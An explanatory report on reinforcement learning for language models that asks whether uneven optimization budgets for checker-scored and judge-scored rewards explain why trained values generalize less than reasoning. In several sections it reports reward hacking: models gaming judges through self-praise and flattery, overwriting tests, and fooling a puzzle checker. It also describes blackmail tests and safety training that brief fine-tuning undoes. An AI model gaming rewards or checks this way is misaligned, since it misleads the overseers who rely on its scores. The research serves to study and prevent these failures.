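# Unequal optimization budgets for verifiable and judge-scored rewards

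## Background: two kinds of reward and the limits on training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model using scores. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing. It accounts for much of current models' skill in mathematics and programming. It also shapes their conduct, such as whether they admit mistakes or tell users what they want to hear.

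Developers mostly score skill and conduct in different ways. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no program can check whether an answer was honest, so developers use another model to judge that. The judge makes mistakes, and a model trained against it for long learns to exploit them. Developers therefore limit this kind of training. Good conduct seems to carry over to new situations less reliably than reasoning does, and one hypothesis is that this happens because conduct gets less training. There are two rival explanations. The poor quality of the scores may be the cause, with the small amount of training a side effect. Or the amount of training may matter little compared with what it contains and what the model was like beforehand.

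### One training step, followed twice

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes several of the policy's answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 32 questions per training step and 16 answers per question.

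Take an example from Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, of a course on training language models: what is the sum of all primes below 20? The answer is 77. Suppose the policy's four attempts end in 77, 77, 78 (it counted 1 as a prime) and 75 (it forgot 2). A short program extracts the final number, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. That score is a verifiable reward. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

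$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here both the mean and the standard deviation are 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and a cap keeps each step small. The policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the two correct attempts, without any explanation that 1 is not a prime.

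A user might ask for an opinion on a plan to quit a job and open a café when the user's own figures show the café losing money every month. Scoring the answer for honesty takes a judge, which is a model that scores answers no program can check. A judge may be a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a general language model with instructions. The instructions often include a rubric, a written list of criteria with weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the judge marks each desired quality as present or absent, and the reward is the weight of the qualities present divided by the total weight. A criterion can also name a fault, and then the answer earns the weight by avoiding it. A rubric for the café question might give 5 points for stating plainly that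 the plan loses money, 3 for pointing to the user's figures and 2 for suggesting a workable change.

| Answer | Score it deserves | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the plan loses money, cites the figures, suggests a change | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| Says the plan loses money and stops there | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| Praises the plan, mentions "some risks", suggests a change | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.34 |
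| Praises the plan, suggests a change | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.37 |

The judge's one mistake was to treat "some risks" as a plain statement that the plan loses money. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria and attributed about a third to this kind of error, in which a judge treats something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it. Because of this mistake, training in the café example makes the evasive answer more likely and the blunt answer less likely, even though correct scoring would have put the blunt answer slightly above the average.

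The policy learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a reward that gives most of a group the same score pushes the advantages toward zero, regardless of how many of those answers are wrong. A lenient judge can cause this by giving full marks too often. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy for which all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them.

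Developers prefer a checker where they can get one, for fairly clear reasons. A checker gives the same output the same score every time, takes little compute, and follows a rule that developers can inspect. A learned judge is an approximation that scores some outputs wrongly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made checkable. In practice, the two kinds of reward often share a training run, and Lambert calls the clean distinction between them pedagogical.

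For this report, the relevant difference between the two kinds of reward is signal quality, meaning how closely a reward tracks what its designers want, including on answers that the policy learns to produce only during training. That last condition is the hardest to meet, because a judge may score ordinary answers much as experts would and still score the unusual ones that emerge in training very badly.

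### Charging the policy for change

Before training starts, developers set aside a copy of the model, the reference model. They track how far the policy has moved from it with the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the café question had only two possible answers, frank and flattering, and training raised the probability of the frank one from 0.2 to 0.8, the divergence would be 0.83 nats. If nothing changed, it would be zero. Lambert explains in the textbook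 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the divergence is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference model hardly ever gives.

A KL penalty makes this movement cost something. Instead of the expected reward alone, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β sets the price. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives it by dividing the objective by −β, which turns it into a KL divergence from one particular distribution, plus a constant. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution:

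$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". So the penalized optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives a flattering answer 99% of the time and a frank one otherwise, and a perfectly accurate judge scores frank answers 1 and flattering answers 0. With β = 1, the odds of a frank answer rise by a factor of 2.7, so even after unlimited training the policy is frank less than 3% of the time. With the same reward and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the policy is frank more than 99% of the time. If a judge's score reflects part quality and part error, a larger β shrinks the effect of both.

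### Three limits and what they cost

Trainers accept such a penalty to limit over-optimization, which is training past the point where true quality rises with reward. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this from overfitting: an overfitted model has memorized its training examples, while an over-optimized one has become better at earning high scores from the judge, even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality rises and falls along a regular curve.

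Besides using the KL penalty, developers can stop training early. They save the policy at intervals, test the saved versions against something other than the training judge, and keep the best. The training score doesn't show which version is best. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak judge, that judge's score kept rising until about the end of the run, while the improvement measured by a panel of three stronger models leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely the same policy is to produce those answers without the rubric. When that gap stops shrinking, the policy has probably learned all it will from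 the rubric.

The simplest way to limit training is to fix a small number of steps in advance. DeepSeek, for example, used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

These limits overlap. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of β, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The limits can therefore be described with one quantity, the optimization budget, which is how much training a reward is allowed to drive, measured in steps, sampled answers, compute or KL divergence. The budget gap is the difference between the budgets of verifiable and judge-scored rewards. However, there is no simple conversion between these units. Gao and colleagues found that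 reinforcement learning uses far more KL than the simpler method of sampling many answers and keeping the best, and they note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

All of these limits keep the policy from learning good behavior as well as bad, and they affect rare behavior most, because the reward can only favor answers that the policy produces. If 1 in 100 answers is frank, a group of 16 contains at least one frank answer about 15% of the time, and the other groups contain none to reward. A short run may end before frank answers are common enough to be rewarded regularly.

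### How rewards go wrong

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing what was wanted. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. In these terms, hacking is a rise in bias while true quality stays flat or falls. The parts normally can't be observed separately, so they planted the bias themselves by adding a bonus for favored words, a particular format, phrases of blessing or self-praise. A small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to collect the bonus in six of eight setups. The version that learned to praise itself on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before this training.

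Self-praise also appears when no one has planted it. *OPD Before RL* flagged answers that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric and sent them to another grader, and the score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. A related problem affected a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after three days because the model was endorsing nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had outweighed the other rewards, while the standard test results looked fine.

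To catch this during training, researchers often use a gold judge, a stronger judge whose scores are not used for training and serve as a proxy for true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy with both the training judge and the gold judge every 20 steps and checks whether the gap between their scores widens. A constant bias in either judge cannot widen the gap. But the gold judge can also be wrong, and this comparison will not reveal an error that both judges share.

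Checkers can be hacked too. Models have overwritten the tests that were supposed to check their code. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler case in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles where the model sees some trains heading east and others heading west and must find the rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and the checker accepted the list because it compared only the resulting labels. Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. They then trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. Cheating grew during training with the original checker but stayed near zero with one that included the renaming test.

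Someone found the hole in the checker and wrote a rule that closed it. That kind of repair distinguishes checkers from judges more than any immunity to hacking does. Mahmoud and colleagues greatly reduced hacking by using a stronger judge, but a good part of what the policy newly earned credit for was still wrong. Even for checkers, researchers disagree about how much training adds to hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which the policy inherits its hacks from its starting model and another in which reinforcement learning amplifies them.

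### Deep and shallow generalization

In reasoning, generalization is deep when a model has learned a method that still works when the problem changes, and shallow when it has learned only surface features of its training examples. Lambert describes a test by Chu and colleagues that changes the rules after training. In a card game, the picture cards count as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 afterwards. In a navigation task, directions switch from north and east to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the altered navigation task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on worked examples cut it to 1.3%.

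For values, the corresponding idea is value generalization, or how far trained conduct, such as honesty, holds under pressure and in situations unlike those in training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, separates this into generalization, which means the conduct carries over to new domains, and persistence, which means the model resists people who try to push it into bad behavior. In one of the study's training conversations, a user asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier really exists. The rubric rewards plainly retracting the claim and inventing no new citations. If the model learned this lesson deeply, the effect would show up far from medicine, such as when a coding assistant admits that its tests never ran.

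A model can do very well on a test of its values even if it has learned them only shallowly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas built like those in a test for blackmail. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from that training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar pattern for a different kind of training. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AI made it behave worse in settings close to the documents, but not in more realistic chat and agent tests.

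Reasoning and values are hard to compare on one scale. The altered card game still has a right answer, so accuracy means the same thing before and after the change. A test of honesty usually needs a judge, which brings back the measurement problem from training. It is also unclear whether values are a single thing that can be measured. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of only 0.107, where 1 would mean that the tests rank the models identically. That is more than chance, and some groups of tests do move together, but a model's resistance to flattery is a poor guide to whether it cheats on code. Nobody has a way to tell whether moving from medicine to coding is as big a change as giving the picture cards a new value. The claim that values generalize less well than reasoning is therefore a loose comparison,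 and it is safer to ask what makes each of them generalize better or worse.

A poor judge could limit value generalization directly, through the smaller optimization budget it leads developers to choose, or both. The direct harm comes from training on the judge's errors, as when the blunt answer about the café became less likely although nothing was wrong with it. More training would only repeat the error. The budget shrinks because developers expect the policy to exploit the judge's errors, so they raise β or stop early. The policy may then never learn an honest habit that the judge was rewarding correctly most of the time. If the budget itself matters, more training against an equally good judge should make honesty generalize further, and cutting mathematics training to the same size should make reasoning shallower. If the errors do direct harm, a better judge should help even with the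 same budget.

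## The argument that values are shallow because they are trained less

Written out as premises, the budget explanation looks like this:

1. Trained values carry over to new situations less well than trained reasoning does.
2. Developers keep judge-scored training short and hold the policy close to the reference model, while they let verifiable rewards drive much more change.
3. A trait generalizes deeply only after sustained optimization.
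4. So the budget gap explains at least part of the difference between values and reasoning.

Each premise has its own supporters, but someone who accepts one premise need not accept the conclusion. The words "at least part" make the argument fairly modest, since a judge's errors may separately do harm. The argument fails only if a bigger budget, with an equally good judge, would not make values any less shallow.

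### Evidence that trained conduct stays narrow

The broadest statement comes from a developer, Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and gives this as one reason for what Anthropic's researchers on the inner workings of models now study. Attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behavior in only a narrow range of contexts. Anthropic's blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern.

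A narrowly trained model can behave well in the situations it usually meets and still have learned very little that would help it in strange ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but worries about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

The most detailed measurements concern refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them before safety training and to none afterwards. Making its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1% even without safety training, because the model had already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue.

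Safety training seems to take advantage of this. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models at each token (a word or piece of a word) along a set of harmful answers. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so most of the KL "budget" went to those first tokens. When the researchers supplied the first several tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models produced harmful content more than half the time. The training was also easy to undo. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

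Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the evidence has become more complicated since. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusals as a known property of current models, but it relies on the 2024 result for this claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a more cautious survey, finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models but not enough to show that this stage of training changes only style.

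*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through an answer, then examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart from that state, and became easier to tell apart the further the answer had gone. So a model may register that an answer is harmful long after it has stopped acting on that information. For refusals, training may have failed to link recognizing harm to stopping, and building that link could be a much smaller job than teaching the model what harm is.

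"Shallow" has two meanings in this evidence. Qi and colleagues measured depth within a single answer, while Lindsey's point is about breadth across situations. A model might have depth without breadth if it keeps refusing to the end of an answer, but only for requests that resemble its training data. The evidence that trained conduct is often narrow is stronger than the evidence that it is narrower than reasoning.

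### Why judge-scored runs stay short

The best-known argument for the second premise is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is judge-scored training in which the judge is a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Karpathy contrasts it with the training of AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo played games and learned from whether it won.

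Training AlphaGo by RLHF instead would mean showing people pairs of board positions, asking which they liked better, collecting perhaps 100,000 such choices and fitting a reward model to them. AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that people tend to like. Karpathy objects that people's impressions of a position may be misleading and, much worse, that the program would soon find positions that the reward model scores very highly by accident. After enough training, a language model may likewise answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score it very highly. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the language model finds others. Karpathy concludes that RLHF can run for "a few hundred/thousand steps" before developers have to stop it.

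Karpathy still calls RLHF useful, partly because people find it easier to pick the best of several poems than to write one. His criticism is about problem-solving. He makes no claim about how far honesty or any other trained conduct carries over to new situations, so his post supports only the premise about short runs. His explanation for the short runs also fits poorly with the budget argument, because he blames the reward model.

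Part of the post is out of date. Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly achieved "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Long runs have since become normal in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Judges have also improved, so the post's figure of a few hundred or a few thousand steps is a rule of thumb from 2024. Published training runs are a better guide to the present gap.

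Judge-scored reinforcement learning is only one of the stages that shape conduct. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, start from their Google DeepMind team's earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, causes many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models. They traced one trait, blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts didn't. If imitation shapes conduct this much, a short reinforcement learning run doesn't by itself show that values received little optimization. A fair comparison would have to count the imitation stage for both values and reasoning.

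### What a KL budget can buy

The KL penalty gives "close to the reference model" an exact meaning, so we can calculate how much a given penalty allows conduct to change. The calculation starts from the optimal policy Lambert derives, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

Now sort the possible answers into those that show some behavior, such as admitting a mistake, and those that don't. Let $p_0$ be the reference model's probability of showing it, $p$ the trained policy's, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the judge scores the admission higher. Dividing one group's probability by the other's cancels the rescaling factor:

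$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

For example, a model might admit its mistakes 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), and a judge might score admissions 1 point higher than evasions.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final probability | KL spent (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

These are end points. At β = 1 the policy settles at 0.23 however long the run goes on, so extra steps achieve nothing unless developers also lower β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A short run may stop well before it reaches the optimum. "More optimization" therefore has to mean more movement away from the reference model, whether from a lower β or a longer run.

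The last column follows from the definition of KL divergence applied to the two groups of answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

When the behavior becomes certain ($p = 1$), the second term disappears and the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p_0)$. For a starting probability of 0.1, this is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. This is the most divergence needed to make the behavior more frequent, assuming the policy changes only how often it admits mistakes. Also changing how it words the admissions increases the divergence.

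The cost depends on how rare the behavior was at the start:

| Starting probability | Cost of certainty (nats) | Probability that 1 nat can buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.22 |

A tight budget is most limiting for behavior that the model rarely shows, and a fixed β limits such behavior even more. At β = 0.5 and with the same 1-point advantage, a behavior that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.45, while one that starts at 0.001 ends at 0.007. The budget argument is most convincing if the values that matter most under pressure are ones a model seldom displays beforehand.

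The same arithmetic also limits the argument, because the KL divergence needed to make a behavior certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A one-in-a-thousand behavior needs about 7 nats on the prompts where it arises. If only one training prompt in a hundred gives the model a mistake to admit, that comes to 0.07 nats averaged over all training prompts. The KL budget should therefore be enough for a good deal of honest conduct, if training uses it for that. In practice, training also uses it to change length, tone and format, and to fit the judge's errors.

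Only the ratio $\Delta/\beta$ appears in the formula, so a small optimization budget is hard to distinguish from a weak signal. Suppose the judge scores each answer wrongly at random one time in five, giving 0 in place of 1 or the reverse. The average advantage of an admission drops from 1 to 0.6. At $\beta = 0.5$ the final probability is then 0.27 instead of 0.45, the same as with a perfect judge and $\beta = 0.83$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 brings it back to 0.45. More optimization can make up for random errors, but not for a judge that consistently prefers the evasive answer. In that case $\Delta$ is negative, and lowering $\beta$ makes the honest answer even less likely.

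The formula applies only to the prompts used in training. A policy could admit its mistakes 99.96% of the time on those prompts for some narrow reason that fails everywhere else. The argument therefore needs its third premise to support a conclusion about how values generalize.

### Whether longer training brings depth

The premise that deep generalization needs sustained optimization has the least support. The intuition is that early in training, a policy makes whatever change raises the reward most easily, which for refusals is a stock opening phrase. Only continued pressure in varied situations would force it to learn something more general. AlphaGo shows what a long run can achieve, but only within one game. The card and navigation experiments by Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation, which are different kinds of training rather than different amounts of it.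 OpenAI's study of beneficial traits is more relevant because it devoted a small fixed share of a run to good conduct.

For refusals, there is a direct argument against the premise. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers a model that receives one harm score for a complete answer. At each point in the answer, the expected harm depends on the tokens so far. Young proves that the training signal at a position equals the covariance between the expected harm after the next token and the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero, so there is no training signal at that position.

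If an answer opens with a refusal and this settles that it will be harmless, nothing after the opening affects the score, so training leaves the later positions as they were in the original model. Young calls the point where harm is settled the "harm horizon". Longer training can't deepen the refusal, because positions past this point receive no signal at any step. On this view, shallow refusals are the best solution to the objective that developers set.

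Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar result for two other methods, imitation and direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model). Once a refusal has begun, the model already expects the rest of it. Tokens that a model predicts with near certainty produce very small updates, so the updates are concentrated at the beginning, and Lyu and colleagues argue that they stay there as training continues. Their proof assumes near certainty, but in the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the expected next token rose sharply after the opening to only about 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than the one they prove.

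Young's theorem limits the budget argument by showing that simply prolonging ordinary refusal training would not make refusals deep. But plenty of conduct has no early horizon. After an hour of work, a coding assistant can still be honest or dishonest about whether its tests ran in the last sentence of its report, and the training signal reaches that sentence. The theorem also does not cover breadth, meaning whether a habit learned in medicine carries over to coding.

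The theorem suggests another reason why reasoning might go deeper. In a long mathematical solution, a slip at almost any step can change the final answer. Expected correctness therefore keeps changing until late in the solution, and by Young's formula each of those steps receives some signal. A refusal may be settled in five tokens. If so, reasoning would end up deeper than refusals even with identical budgets, because its outcome is decided later in the answer. Young doesn't draw this comparison, but it follows from the result, and there is no obvious way to defend the budget argument against it in the case of refusals.

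The proposed remedies support the same conclusion. Young proposes adding a penalty at every position for failing to turn back toward safety after a bad start. The solution has the same form as the one above, with the penalty adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that begin harmfully and then change to a refusal, and the effects of safety training reached further into the answer.

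Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, had a language model score a policy's reasoning as well as its final answer, with separate scores for whether the policy assessed the request's safety, avoided harmful content, stayed consistent and offered something useful. They call these rewards verifiable, but a judge produces them. In their KL analysis, the training changed the policy throughout the answer, not only at the start, so judge-scored training can be deep in this sense. They also first trained the policy to imitate safety reasoning and selected prompts by difficulty, so their result can't show which ingredient was responsible. Still, all these remedies change what the training rewards or contains, rather than adding more of the same training.

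### Erosion by long reasoning training

A second version of the argument is that developers may train values well enough at first, only for the long reasoning run that follows to erode them. The budget gap then matters as a ratio, as when a short period of honesty training is followed by a very long period of mathematics training. This report calls this the erosion version and the original the undertraining version.

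The mechanism is easy to state. Let $g_s$ be the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the model's values fastest, and $g_r$ the direction that would improve its reasoning fastest. A step of size $\eta$ along $g_r$ changes the measured values by about

$$\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

When the two directions conflict, their inner product is negative, and every step of reasoning training makes the model's conduct slightly worse. Sun and colleagues apply the same argument to the opposite case, the "safety tax" that safety training imposes on reasoning, and remove the part of the safety update that conflicts with reasoning. The inner product is symmetric, so the same conflict would let reasoning training erode values. Small losses could add up over thousands of steps, but they need not, because the inner product can become zero or positive as the weights change.

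Theory gives some reason to expect briefly trained values to be fragile. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes work by Ji and colleagues (2025), who treat training as compression and conclude that later fine-tuning undoes alignment in inverse proportion to the size of the alignment dataset. On their account, the model reverts toward what it learned in pretraining, and alignment from a small dataset is lost first. This can happen quickly, as when six steps of fine-tuning undid Llama-2's refusals, but the training data in that case was itself harmful, unlike mathematics problems.

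The direct evidence on reasoning training is less alarming. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without making the models less safe. This is evidence against the claim that such training generally erodes a model's values. It does not show whether much longer runs would have the same result, or whether honesty under pressure would hold up as well as safety did.

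The effect of longer reasoning can be mistaken for damage to a model's values from training. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) varied how long models reasoned before answering, without changing their weights. On its measure of alignment failure, Qwen3-8B went from 7.3% with no reasoning to 16.6% at a reasoning length of 4,096 tokens, and the larger Qwen3-14B went from 3.1% to 5.4%. Reasoning training tends to make models reason for longer, so someone who tested a model before and after such training could blame the training for damaging its values when the longer reasoning had caused the decline in conduct. A fair test has to compare the model before and after training at the same reasoning length.

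Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The method might show whether rewarding correct answers during a mathematics run selects against honest behavior or does not affect it.

### What each version predicts

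Both versions blame unequal budgets, but they disagree about what would happen if developers changed the training.

| Change or test | Undertraining version | Erosion version |
|---|---|---|
| Train longer against an equally good judge | Good conduct holds in more kinds of new situations | Conduct starts out stronger and then declines during reasoning training |
| Shorten the reasoning run and leave conduct training alone | Reasoning becomes narrower; conduct stays about the same | Conduct improves |
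| Test conduct just before the reasoning run | Already narrow | Broad, and narrower afterwards |
| Move conduct training to the end | Little difference | Conduct holds up better |
| Lower β | Rare conduct gains the most | No particular pattern |

The most useful experiment is to shorten the reasoning run, because the two versions of the argument imply different results for the model's conduct. Testing conduct midway through training takes less compute and is nearly as informative. Longer judge-scored training is the natural test of undertraining, but it is hard to do cleanly because the judge has to remain equally good as the policy learns to produce new kinds of answers, and the improvement has to appear on an independent measure, in situations far from the training data.

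Several results would count against the undertraining argument. If a long run with a reliable judge improved conduct only in situations like those in training, sustained optimization would not be enough to make values deep. If a small amount of well-chosen training improved conduct across many domains, sustained optimization would not be necessary either, and the premise would be false however large the budget gap. The erosion version would be weakened if conduct stayed the same through a long reasoning run with reasoning length held constant.

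A good result from lowering β would be harder to interpret. Since the optimum depends only on $\Delta/\beta$, a judge that separated honest from evasive answers more sharply would move the policy in the same way. To attribute the improvement to the budget, an experimenter would have to keep the judge fixed and change β or the number of steps. A second experiment would then improve the judge while keeping the budget fixed, to measure the judge's effect separately.

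## The reply that a weak signal dictates the small budget

Critics of the budget argument say that developers' distrust of the judge fully explains the small budget. In their view, good conduct stays shallow because nobody can score it reliably, and a longer run against the same judge would only teach the policy more of the judge's mistakes. They can accept that the budget gap exists and still deny that closing it would help.

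### How true quality rises and falls

The classic evidence comes from 2022 experiments at OpenAI, in which Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect judge. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each small model then served as the judge in a training run, usually with no KL penalty, while the gold judge scored the policy separately.

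The training judge's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the improvement over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each set of runs ($b$ is unrelated to the penalty weight β). Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the gains erode as the policy moves away from where it started. The formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't describe the very beginning of a run.

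When the researchers changed only the size of the judge, a single value of $a$ fitted all the runs, while $b$ fell smoothly as the judge grew, so a larger judge stayed useful for longer. More training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

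The same formula fits methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The gold judge is a model, so these experiments do not measure any gap between its preferences and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the law might not hold for policies that can.

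### Where the peak lies

The best budget follows from the formula. Differentiating gives

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b$$

which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum:

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{2a}{b} - 2\right), \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

The values below are invented, with $a = 1$ throughout:

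| b | Best KL budget (nats) | Quality gained at the peak | KL at which all gains are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

Cutting $b$ by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3, makes the best budget more than five times as large. For a nearly flawless reward, $b$ would be close to zero and no run could reach the peak, which is already at about 66 million nats when $b = 0.1$. Gao and colleagues didn't fit their law to checkers, but if it extends to them, it explains the budget gap well, since developers would be training on each reward about as far as its errors allow.

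Developers can improve the signal by collecting more preference data, but this seems to increase the usable budget only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true quality for a simplified model of the problem:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of $M$. In the experiments, $M$ grew 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which by this rule justifies only about 6 more nats.

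The best gold score Aouad and colleagues could reach grew about as the theory predicts, but a slightly different curve fitted almost as well. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Those methods use much less KL than reinforcement learning does, so their KL values in nats can't be compared directly with those in the table above.
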